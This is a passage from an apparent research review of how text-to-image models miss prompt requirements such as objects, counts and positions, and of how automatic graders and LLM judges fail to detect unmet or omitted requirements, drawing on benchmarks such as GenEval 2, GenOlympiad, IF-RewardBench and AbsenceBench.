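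The same experiment shows that an overall similarity score is a poor measure of whether an image is correct. On the two-object prompts, Patcher raised the share of correct images by almost 31 percentage points, while the CLIP score rose only from 30.5 to 30.9.

### Which object disappears

The order of the words has a large effect on which object survives. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 400 prompts that each named two animals. They then swapped the animals and ran the prompts again from the same starting noise. An object detector, which agreed with people 81% of the time, sorted the images:

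| The image contains | "A and B" | "B and A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both animals | 12.25% | 11.75% |
| A blend of the two | 20.25% | 18.75% |
| Only A | 46.00% | 21.75% |
| Only B | 20.00% | 47.00% |
| Neither | 1.50% | 0.75% |

Whichever animal was named first in the prompt was more than twice as likely to be the only one shown. When the prompt named three animals, all three appeared in at most 1% of images. In one ordering of the three, the first animal appeared alone in 24.7% of images, the second in 14.4% and the third in 4.8%.

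The model was also more likely to leave out one animal when it included the other. It almost never left out both, which it would have done fairly often if the misses were independent. Excluding the blends, the figures for "A and B" give a correlation (φ) of about −0.65 between the two animals, compared with an average of 0.067 for pairs of Vasileva's writing rules.

This is the clearest case so far of a model selecting clauses by salience, because it provides both necessary pieces of evidence. First, the model can draw the missing animal. When Chen and colleagues hid the second animal's words from the image network, the first appeared alone in 89% of images, and when they hid the first animal's words, the second appeared alone in 82%. Second, the position of an animal's name in the prompt predicts whether the animal appears. Difficulty stays fixed because each pair of prompts asks for the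 same two animals. Stopping too soon may explain why late words go missing from an IFScale report, but it can't explain the missing animals because a diffusion model works on the whole picture at once.

However, order mostly affects which animal goes missing and has little influence on whether one does. About two thirds of the images lacked an animal, whichever animal the prompt named first. In about a fifth of the images, the second animal appeared and the first didn't. The random starting noise and the particular animals presumably matter too. The omissions depend on prominence in the prompt, and they don't support the idea that models drop what nobody will notice, because a missing dog is obvious.

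Chen and colleagues attribute missing objects to the text encoder. In CLIP's encoder, each token's vector can take in information only from the tokens before it. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains information about the cat, but not the reverse. To test whether this matters, they replaced the second animal's vector with one from a prompt that named only that animal. The share of images with only the second animal rose from 20% to 30.25%, and the share with only the first barely changed, at 44%. But the share with both fell from 12.25% to 7%. The mixing seems to cause part of the bias towards the first animal, but removing it this way made omissions more common.

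Training may be another cause. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) encoded captions that listed four objects and checked which single object each caption's vector most resembled. With OpenAI's CLIP, it was the first object 50% of the time and the fourth 7%. The figures were 44% and 14% for a version of CLIP whose text encoder processes text in both directions, so left-to-right processing can't be the whole cause. Abbasi and colleagues point to the training captions, where the largest object tends to appear early. Their test uses a single vector for the whole caption, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of all the tokens, so the bias may be weaker there.

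The bias toward the first object looks milder in longer lists. *Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 images from four-object prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the first object 17.8% of the time and the fourth 12.0%. SDXL, a larger model from 2023, drew the first 33.3% of the time and the fourth 25.5%.

Attend-and-Excite reduces neglect without removing the bias toward the first object. In Chen and colleagues' test, it raised the share of images with both animals from 14.5% to 34.0%, though the first animal was still about twice as likely as the second to appear alone (26% against 12%). Chang and colleagues' human judges passed 83.6% of the method's images from the same version of Stable Diffusion, but Chen and colleagues used only pairs of animals, which the model easily blends, and relied on a detector.

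### Prompts that arrive incomplete

Some clauses go missing simply because the prompt is too long. CLIP's text encoder has room for 77 tokens, and Stable Diffusion cuts off anything longer, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) describes. Two of those tokens mark the start and end, which leaves 75 for the prompt. Rare words take more than one token each; "sombrero" takes two. If someone describes a street scene in 120 tokens and mentions a red bicycle at the end, the words "red bicycle" never reach the image network, so the model would omit the bicycle however easy it was to draw and however strongly the prompt emphasised it.

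Truncation looks the same as neglect in the finished image and also favours early clauses, so a test of long prompts can easily confuse the two. It can't explain the experiments above, because "a cat and a dog" is only five tokens long. For longer prompts, counting the tokens shows whether any text was cut off. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports such a check on 62,094 prompts written from medical notes. Adding the patient's age, sex and race took seven tokens and pushed only five prompts over the limit, so lost text could not explain why the images got worse.

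Text late in a prompt can count for less even when it fits within the text encoder's input limit. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that putting copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of captions that averaged 47 tokens made CLIP and similar models worse at matching the captions to the right images.

Developers have since raised the limit. *Long-CLIP* (2024) describes an encoder that accepts longer prompts and works inside SDXL. The image model *i1* (2026) uses newer encoders, most of them taken from language models, and allows nearly all of them 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 English words. Any text beyond that is still cut off.

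### Order in later models

Later models omit fewer objects. On the two-object prompts of GenEval, a standard test, the 2024 models FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large score 81% and 89%, according to *DCText* (2025). But *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) still lists neglected objects among the common failures of such models, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that both families do markedly worse when prompts name more objects.

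The order of mention also still matters, but in a different way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, found that it influences where objects go and which of them does what. They call this order-to-space bias and measured it in nine models with a benchmark of 4,300 cases. They scored the arrangement only in images that contained both objects, so their results don't show whether order affects omission.

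One part of the benchmark uses prompts that say nothing about position, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". If *L* images have the first-mentioned animal on the left and *R* have it on the right, the score is

$$100 \times \left|\frac{L - R}{L + R}\right|$$

A score of 0 means an even split, and 88.8 means about 94% of the images have the same arrangement. Another part uses scenes with a known layout, such as a clock face, which has the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right. A prompt that mentions the 9 first matches this layout, and one that mentions the 3 first reverses it.

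| Model | Left-right score, neutral prompts | Correct when order matches layout | Correct when order is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 52.6 | 83.3% | 23.6% |
| FLUX-dev | 88.8 | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 81.8% | 28.2% |
| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 90.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Image | 86.4 | 79.5% | 15.3% |
| Nano Banana | 81.0 | 93.2% | 17.6% |

Either arrangement satisfies a neutral prompt, so those results show a tendency rather than errors. The last column does show errors. When the order is reversed, all nine models put things in the wrong place more than 70% of the time, though even these prompts only imply the layout and don't state it.

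The editing tests are closer to partial compliance because the requirement is explicit. The model receives a picture, such as one with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a prompt that gives each animal an action. The eight models that can edit images assigned the actions correctly 74% to 96% of the time when the prompt named the left-hand animal first, and 62% to 92% of the time when it named the right-hand one first. GPT-Image's accuracy dropped the most, by almost 15 percentage points. The drops are far smaller than in the clock-face test, so the starting picture evidently helps.

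Zhang and colleagues trace this tendency to web captions. In two large collections of captioned images, the first of two things mentioned was on the left in 89% and 87% of the cases they could check. The models seem to have learned this pattern and to apply it where it doesn't hold.

As with neglect, the early steps matter most. The researchers took 500 images in which FLUX-dev had followed the order of mention and swapped that order partway through generation. Swapping at the first step changed the layout about a quarter of the time, compared with about 2% at the fifth. Starting with a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switching to "a man and a woman in a park" at the second step cut the left-right score from 89.9 to 21.8. Retraining on mirrored copies of 2,000 captioned pictures helped less, raising FLUX-dev's accuracy on reversed prompts from 24.7% to 49.3%.

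## Image models of 2025 and 2026 on prompts with many requirements

The best recent image models draw nearly every object that a prompt names. They still miscount objects and put them in the wrong places, and these errors become more common as prompts add requirements. Automatic graders have not improved as quickly as the models.

### A grader that failed correct pictures

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image models on 553 short prompts of six kinds: a single object, two objects, two to four of the same object, a coloured object, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours. An object detector finds the objects in the image, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program checks the counts and positions. An image passes only if every element is right. The best model in 2023 passed 61% of the time overall, and no model passed more than 15% of the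 time on positions. The automatic grades matched people's judgments on 83% of images, close to the 88% on which people agreed with one another.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether this was still true. They collected 23,226 human judgments on images from eight models, with three people judging each image. The table gives the share of images that passed:

| Model | GenEval's grader | People |
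| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The grader's scores were about right for the older models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. The grader's detector learned from COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them and toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms or hands. When a newer model correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

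Recent image models satisfy most short prompts. When the models drew from longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, and at least 94.8% of those from each of the other three recent models. Automatic scoring can fail correct answers, or it can pass answers that break rules, as the LLM judge that Harada and colleagues tested did.

The errors also change the ranking. GenEval's grader scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, while people rate Gemini slightly higher. Developers still report GenEval scores. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists Google's Nano Banana Pro at 0.83, below FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image at 0.87, but the errors found in the audit were several times larger than that difference.

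### Three to ten requirements

*ConceptMix* (2024), an early test with longer prompts, drew concepts from eight categories and was the first benchmark to combine more than five concepts in one prompt. An image earned a point only if it matched every concept in its prompt.

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten clauses. The clauses, which they call atoms, are objects, attributes, counts and relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two objects, two attributes, two counts and a relation. Many of the combinations are odd, so a model can't rely on having seen the scene before.

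For half of the prompts, people ticked off each clause that the image met. The "rewritten" columns are for prompts that GPT-4o had expanded into detailed descriptions:

| Model | Per-clause rate | Per-clause, rewritten | All-clause rate | All-clause, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 45.3% | – | 4.3% | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 80.4% | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 76.8% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
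| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 85.3% | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

Even in the best result, 35.8%, nearly two thirds of the images got something wrong. Independent errors could produce a rate this low. If Qwen-Image met each clause 85.3% of the time and missed clauses independently, it would complete about 38% of prompts, averaged over the eight lengths. Such errors are very different from those of early Stable Diffusion, where drawing one animal made the other less likely to appear.

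The models missed some kinds of requirement much more often than others. Without rewriting, Gemini drew 99% of the objects and got 91% of the attributes right, but only 70% of the counts and 70% of the positions. Qwen-Image also drew 99% of the objects but got only 60% of the positions right. The object figures are slightly high because an image that shows two kangaroos instead of six is still marked correct for "kangaroos".

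Objects are the most prominent part of a prompt, but they also seem to be the easiest part to draw. Gemini failed 42% of the prompts with only three clauses, such as "two metal toys", even though these have few competing requirements. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in older open models in *FineGRAIN*, which used 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure. FLUX gave objects the right colours in 93% of images, but it never passed the prompts on exact counts or long passages of text. Neither study moved a clause within the prompt or changed its emphasis, so neither can show whether models miss a requirement because it is less prominent or because it is harder to draw.

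Each clause also becomes harder to satisfy as a prompt gains more of them. If Gemini missed clauses independently, at its average rate for each kind, it would satisfy every clause in a prompt like "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" about 22% of the time. It fully satisfied 4% of the prompts with ten clauses, or about two images in 50. Harada and colleagues found a similar decline in how well models follow writing rules. A crowded scene probably makes each count and position harder to get right.

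### Asking about one part at a time

People can't check every new model, so Kamath and colleagues also designed an automatic grader, Soft-TIFA, which improves on two earlier methods, VQAScore and TIFA. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. For TIFA, a language model writes several questions about the prompt, and the score is the share that a vision-language model answers correctly.

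Soft-TIFA asks one question per clause, written from a template, and records the probability *P*(*a*ᵢ) that the vision-language model gives to the correct answer. For a prompt with *N* clauses, it combines these probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the per-clause rate, and the geometric mean (GM) is meant to estimate the all-clause rate. For one image of the bicycles and cows, the model assigned a 99% probability to five of the clauses being right but almost none to "four" bicycles or "three" cows, so the AM is 0.71 and the GM is 0.01.

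Kamath and colleagues measured how often each method scores a fully correct image above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 94.5% for the geometric mean (GM), 93.0% for the arithmetic mean (AM), 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The GM and the AM use the same answers, so the difference between them comes entirely from how much a failed clause lowers the score. The AM lets the five correct clauses make up for the two wrong counts.

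Separate questions may also be less leading. "How many bicycles are in the image?" doesn't reveal the expected number, but asking whether the image shows four bicycles does. Hayes and colleagues found that for some kinds of failure, vision-language models were more likely to call an image correct if they saw the original prompt. On prompts that some models passed and others failed, their method, which also asks targeted questions, agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore.

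Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy than VQAScore on images from models released after the vision-language model VQAScore used. With GPT-4o answering the questions, however, VQAScore was slightly more accurate than Soft-TIFA's GM (91.2% against 90.6%). Soft-TIFA also scores verbs such as "chasing" much too low, giving recent models 31% where people gave them 65%.

A model's GM can be higher than the share of prompts it completes. If nine clauses are certainly right and the tenth has a 10% chance of being right, the image has a 10% chance of being fully correct, but its GM is 79%. Gemini's average GM was 44.6%, while people found that it completed 31.0% of the prompts.

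*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports a GM of 34.2% and an AM of 79.1% for FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an open model from 2026. These scores are roughly level with Qwen-Image's in the original test, so FLUX.2-Klein-9B probably satisfies every clause of a prompt well below 34% of the time.

Mun and colleagues then had a system check each image and try again. A language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of checks, and vision tools mark each one as satisfied, uncertain or violated. The system edits the image to fix a local fault such as a wrong colour, and draws a new one if the layout is wrong. This raised the GM from 34.2% to 71.5%, with an average of 13.6 drawings or edits per prompt. Choosing the best of 32 images by an overall score reached only 41.6%.

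The image model can therefore meet many of the requirements it misses on the first try, but the system has to detect which ones those are. The comparison also reflects other differences, since the checking system rewrites prompts and edits images. It still reached 64.0% without editing. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary prompts. In a test with 200 ordinary prompts, people showed no significant preference for its images over those from the other methods, either for quality or for following the prompt.

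### Scenes that a program can check

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreliable judges by using prompts for coloured circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds. A program finds the shapes from the pixels and checks every requirement. Each prompt describes a scene that a generator has already laid out, so at least one correct picture always exists.

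OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 met every requirement in 86.9% of the 10,000 main tasks. Its rate fell from 97.7% on the simplest fifth to 65.7% on the most complex. FLUX.2-dev, the best open model, met every requirement in 19.2% of the main tasks. On 720 harder tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 had the highest rate at 21.4%, and GPT-Image-2 was second at 10.3%. Nano Banana Pro's rate was 4.6%.

On the harder tasks, the seven commercial models satisfied an average of 95% of the requirements about colour and shape but 56% of those about touching and containment. They did worst on requirements about whole groups of shapes. They drew two groups of equal size in 31% of the checks that required it, and placed each shape of one group inside a different shape of another group in 34%.

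As with Vasileva's writing rules, models do worst on counts and other requirements that depend on the whole output. All of the shapes are plainly visible, so the difficulty of these requirements explains this pattern better than a tendency to neglect inconspicuous details. The Gemini models also occasionally declined a task, wrongly claiming that its requirements contradicted each other.

Training can fix some of these failures. Li and colleagues used the program's scores to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which had completed 2.8% of the main tasks. Training on simple scenes raised this to 28.3%, and training on scenes as complex as those in the test raised it to 46.6%.

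The model trained on simple scenes was tested on scenes more complex than any in its training. It closed 79% of the gap to the model trained on complex scenes in partial scores for counts, but only 55% of the gap in how often every count in a scene was right. Li and colleagues conclude that simple scenes teach individual requirements and complex scenes teach how to combine them. Unrelated errors would explain some of the difference, because one wrong count is enough to make a whole scene wrong.

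### One demanding requirement

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, made prompts hard by including a few strict requirements instead of many simple ones. Their 801 prompts are still long, averaging 199 words. They cover nine areas, including exact quantities, physical consistency, text, and what the researchers call latent computation, where the model must work out something the prompt doesn't state.

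Easy questions about each image check that it shows the right sort of scene, and an image that fails any of them scores zero. Hard questions, about two per prompt, check the demanding requirements. The strict score is the share of images that pass every hard question, so it works like an all-clause rate. The relaxed score gives weighted credit for each hard question passed.

For example, one prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The easy questions are whether the picture has many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. The hard questions are whether there are 23 dice and whether their top faces add up to 131.

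The total is harder to meet than it looks because the picture can fall only seven short of 138, the maximum for 23 dice. At least 16 of the dice must show a six, and the rest could all show fives. If 23 dice were rolled, they would typically total about 80. An image model that draws a natural-looking mix can pass both easy questions and get the number of dice right, but it will miss the total. The picture looks right unless someone adds up the dice, but it scores zero on the strict measure and earns partial credit on the relaxed one.

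To grade the image, a vision-language model finds the dice, and the system draws a box around each one. The model checks that every box contains a die and reads its top face. A program then counts the boxes and adds the numbers. If the model can't locate the dice reliably after several tries, the system leaves the task out of the score.

On 117 hard questions that needed these marks, a vision-language model agreed with people 68.4% of the time without them and 91.5% with them. Across all 365 questions in the human study, agreement was 95.3%, and most errors came from the system failing correct images. The people answered the same questions as the model, and the same program turned their answers into verdicts, so the study tests how well the model reads an image but wouldn't reveal a badly designed question or program.

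Here are some of the scores, along with a rating of each model's images for visual appeal by GPT-4.1:

| Model | Relaxed | Strict | Visual appeal (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro | 40.0 | 23.9 | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 28.4 | 15.1 | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 29.6 | 14.9 | 5.51 |
| Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | 15.3 | 5.5 | 2.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 56.1 | 40.5 | 4.61 |
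| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 52.4 | 37.5 | 4.61 |

The Nano Banana Pro images that failed the strict test earned about 21% of the available credit on average. Many of them therefore missed every hard requirement or failed an easy question, and a smaller share were near misses.

The scores are a poor measure of how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that most of a group of five models failed. This selection probably also affects the ranking. The group included GPT-Image-2 but not Nano Banana Pro, and the researchers based their initial examples on typical failures of GPT-Image-2. They also told the AI agent that generated the tasks to avoid several kinds of task that GPT models handle well.

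One prompt that the researchers rejected as too easy asks for a still life of exactly eight objects and lists eight relations between them, such as a pink eraser inside a white bowl. The relations name ten objects, so no picture could satisfy the prompt, but the researchers recorded GPT-Image-2's picture as correct. People grading an image can also check the specific relations and overlook the total number of objects.

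### Working out the picture and drawing it

A model might fail the dice prompt because it can't work out which faces to show or because it can't draw them. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, and the relaxed score from 29.6 to 48.9. A smaller rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference.

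GPT-5.6 Sol also drew the pictures itself by writing code for a web page, which helps to separate the two explanations. These are the strict scores:

| Kind of prompt | GPT-Image-2.5 | With prompts rewritten by Sol | Sol, drawing with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Exact quantities | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
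| Space and 3D | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All nine areas | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

For latent computation, most of the difficulty was in working out what to draw. A rewriter could replace the total of 131 with sixteen sixes and seven fives, so that the image model only had to draw a stated arrangement. With such help, GPT-Image-2.5 did as well as code. Its low score without help therefore doesn't show that it ignored the requirement or couldn't draw the answer.

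Rewriting didn't help with spatial prompts. The strict score fell, although a drop of that size could be chance. Code did much better on these prompts, which suggests a limit in drawing or in how well words can describe a layout. Both methods still failed well over half of all the prompts, so neither a written plan nor exact drawing tools are enough.

Rewriting also helped on GenEval 2, whose prompts require no calculation. It nearly doubled FLUX.1-dev's all-clause rate, from 15.3% to 29.5%. One explanation may be that a longer description makes each object more prominent by giving it more words, which is also how Chang and colleagues brought back missing objects in Stable Diffusion. Another may be that recent image models often train on long captions and handle that style better. Gemini gained only about one point, so the wording may matter less for stronger models.

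### What people vote for

Websites known as arenas show people two images made from the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and rank the models by the votes. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between their relaxed scores and three arena rankings, so people tend to prefer models that are also better at meeting requirements such as the right number of dice. If people voted only for looks, developers would have little reason to make models meet requirements that are hard to see.

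This is evidence against the idea that people reward only looks, but it isn't decisive, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models separately on image quality and on how well they followed the prompt, and the two ratings put the models in almost the same order. A ranking based only on looks would therefore also correlate with one based on following prompts.

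Comparing images from two versions of the same model is more informative. On 160 ordinary prompts, people preferred images from Li and colleagues' shape-trained model to the original model's 71.6% of the time, even though the shape-trained model's automatic aesthetic score was slightly lower. Its scores on other automatic measures of preference were higher, so better prompt-following may not be the only reason people preferred its images. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) gives examples where both images look good and people choose the one that follows the prompt more closely, but a few examples can't show how often this happens.

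Nano Banana Pro is the clearest exception to the correlation. It leads the image models on GenOlympiad but sits in the middle of all three arena rankings. Voters may prefer the look of other models, and GPT-Image-2.5 has a higher score for visual appeal. The way Hu and colleagues selected their prompts could also explain the mismatch. GPT-Image-2 beats Nano Banana Pro on the harder shape tasks and in the expert ratings of prompt-following in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, neither of which relied on that selection.

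*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that voters can prefer an image with an attractive face to one that follows the prompt more closely, which can change the rankings of image models. Changing the voters' instructions didn't seem to remove the bias. Models trained on these preferences can also produce an attractive face when the prompt asks for something else.

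Developers who train on votes may therefore need to reward prompt-following separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million arena votes. That model captures overall preference, including composition and visual quality, but doesn't explicitly check the image against the prompt. The developers added one score for the requested content and another that penalises unwanted additions. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) explains that when developers rely on a single preference score, an image model can raise it through brightness, contrast or style while ignoring the prompt.

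## Judges that do not notice an unmet requirement

A grader that gives no credit for partial work can still give an incomplete answer full marks if it overlooks what is missing, as the LLM judge in Harada and colleagues' test often did. How often this happens depends partly on what the judge has to decide and what it is shown.

### Three forms of judging

Suppose a judge reads the shop manager's letter, which has everything except the case number.

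The simplest form of judging is one overall verdict, such as a score from 0 to 10. The judge must then identify the request's clauses itself and detect when nothing in the letter meets one of them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviews evidence that judges often follow their own reading of a criterion and confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

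A judge can also compare two letters and pick the better one. If both lack the case number, the omission can't affect the choice, and the chosen letter is still unusable. If only one lacks it, the judge may still prefer that letter for its tone.

With a checklist, the judge marks each clause as met or unmet, and a program usually averages the marks. The judge can still miss the absent case number if the checklist omits it, or if the judge accepts something similar, such as an order number. Even if the judge marks the case number as unmet, the letter scores 75%.

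### Polished answers to the wrong request

Early AI judges often chose a polished answer over one that followed the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one follows the instruction. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose correctly 93.5% of the time on 100 pairs adapted from ordinary preference data, but averaged 73.1% on the other 319, which the researchers designed to mislead.

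For the largest group of misleading pairs, the researchers had a weak model answer the instruction and paired its answer with a better-written answer to a similar instruction. Telling GPT-4 to prioritize honest execution of the instruction, along with a few other rules, raised its score to 80.8%, and the best combination of prompts reached 82.8%. ChatGPT scored below chance, partly because the researchers had removed the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

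The LLMBar test is now close to saturated. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) reran its misleading pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 88.7% of them correctly. Also, many of the wrong answers in LLMBar respond to a different request, which should be easier to spot than one unmet requirement.

### Confirming met clauses and finding unmet ones

Wen and colleagues built a benchmark to test judges clause by clause. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 clauses. Some include a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deployed the model) or earlier turns of conversation. A language model split most instructions into checklists, and people corrected every list. For each instruction, a single model wrote eight answers so that they would differ little in style. The researchers used a checking program where one existed. Otherwise, two annotators marked each answer against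 each clause, and a third person settled disagreements.

These marks also produce a ranking, which the researchers call a preference graph. Let *j*ᵤₖ be 1 if answer *u* meets clause *k* and 0 if it doesn't. Answer *v* beats answer *u* only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

A letter that includes everything requested ranks above one that omits the case number, but a letter that omits only the case number and a letter that omits only the refund are not ranked against each other. Two annotators had to confirm each preference, and 71.2% of the preferences passed this check.

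The researchers tested 22 judges, both general language models and reward models. The table shows some results for general models that received the checklist. Kendall's τ measures how well a judge's ranking of the answers matches the graph, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The fourth column is an estimate, explained below.

| Judge | F1 on met clauses | F1 on unmet clauses | Unmet F1 if equally accurate on both | Kendall's τ |
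| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.80 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.77 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.73 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.72 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.65 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.66 | 0.230 |

Every judge scores lower on unmet clauses than on met ones, which Wen and colleagues interpret as a weakness in finding errors. But part of the gap arises because the answers met 74.6% of the clauses, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer kind. The fourth column estimates what each judge would score on unmet clauses if it made mistakes equally often on both kinds. This estimate is rough because it pools all the verdicts, while the researchers computed F1 separately for each instruction.

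For people and Gemini 3 Pro, the shortfall against this estimate is small enough that the averaging might explain it. For the weaker judges it is large, so they mostly err by approving clauses that the answer didn't meet. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B scored about 0.85 on met clauses, the same as a judge that approved everything would.

Judges ranked the answers less accurately without the checklist. When the general models compared answers two at a time, τ fell from 0.572 with the checklist to 0.513 without it for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.395 to 0.288 for DeepSeek-V3.2. No reward model's τ exceeded 0.133. The researchers say this is probably because judges struggle to pick the clauses out of a complex instruction.

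The checklist was no better for choosing a single winner. On 300 new requests with eight answers each, the answers GPT-5-mini chose met 83.8% of the clauses when it used a checklist and 85.7% when it compared whole answers. This may be because a judge that approves too readily gives several answers full marks and then has no way to choose among them.

Judges did better on clauses about numbers and format than on those about style or social situation. They did worse when requests had more clauses and when stronger models wrote the answers. They did worst on a small group of instructions where the system prompt and the user often conflicted. The system prompt should take precedence, but most judges preferred answers that obeyed the user. DeepSeek-V3.2's τ on this group was −0.474.

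### Is absence harder to detect than error?

When a response omits something, a judge has no wrong statement to point to. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find omissions harder to spot. It gave them a poem, number sequence or code change, along with a copy missing about 10% of the lines or numbers, and asked what had been removed. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes.

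Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had added. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, far above their scores for removed lines. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem even without the original to compare against.

In a second, more persuasive experiment, marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by an average of 35.7%. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss gaps because attention works by matching against the keys of tokens in the text, and a missing line has no key. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

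*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. The researchers took notes that recorded all the important facts from a consultation and either removed one fact or added or altered something. The judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers measured how often it scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

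Four of the eight judge designs assessed whether the note was complete as well as accurate. These scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but 0.54 to 0.63 at detecting omissions. The design that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the intact ones. Taking eight votes instead of one, rewording the prompt and having a program optimise it didn't make the judge usable.

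The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first. Letting one judge reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini judge also did better than the main one, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was much better at spotting additions. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of either kind, though that was a different task.

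Turning the search for omissions into a series of lookups helped. One model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checked whether each fact was in the note. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt that told the judge to do all these steps and allowed it to reason caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed most omissions, and the first caught none of the 57 in which the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The first method was also worse than the ordinary judges at noticing additions.

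The method of combining the verdicts also mattered. On a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. Averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average.

Compound requests are easier to judge in one respect, because they state their clauses and the judge doesn't have to extract them from a conversation. The medical results are a better guide to requirements that a request only implies.

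### Feedback from a judge that has not seen the constraints

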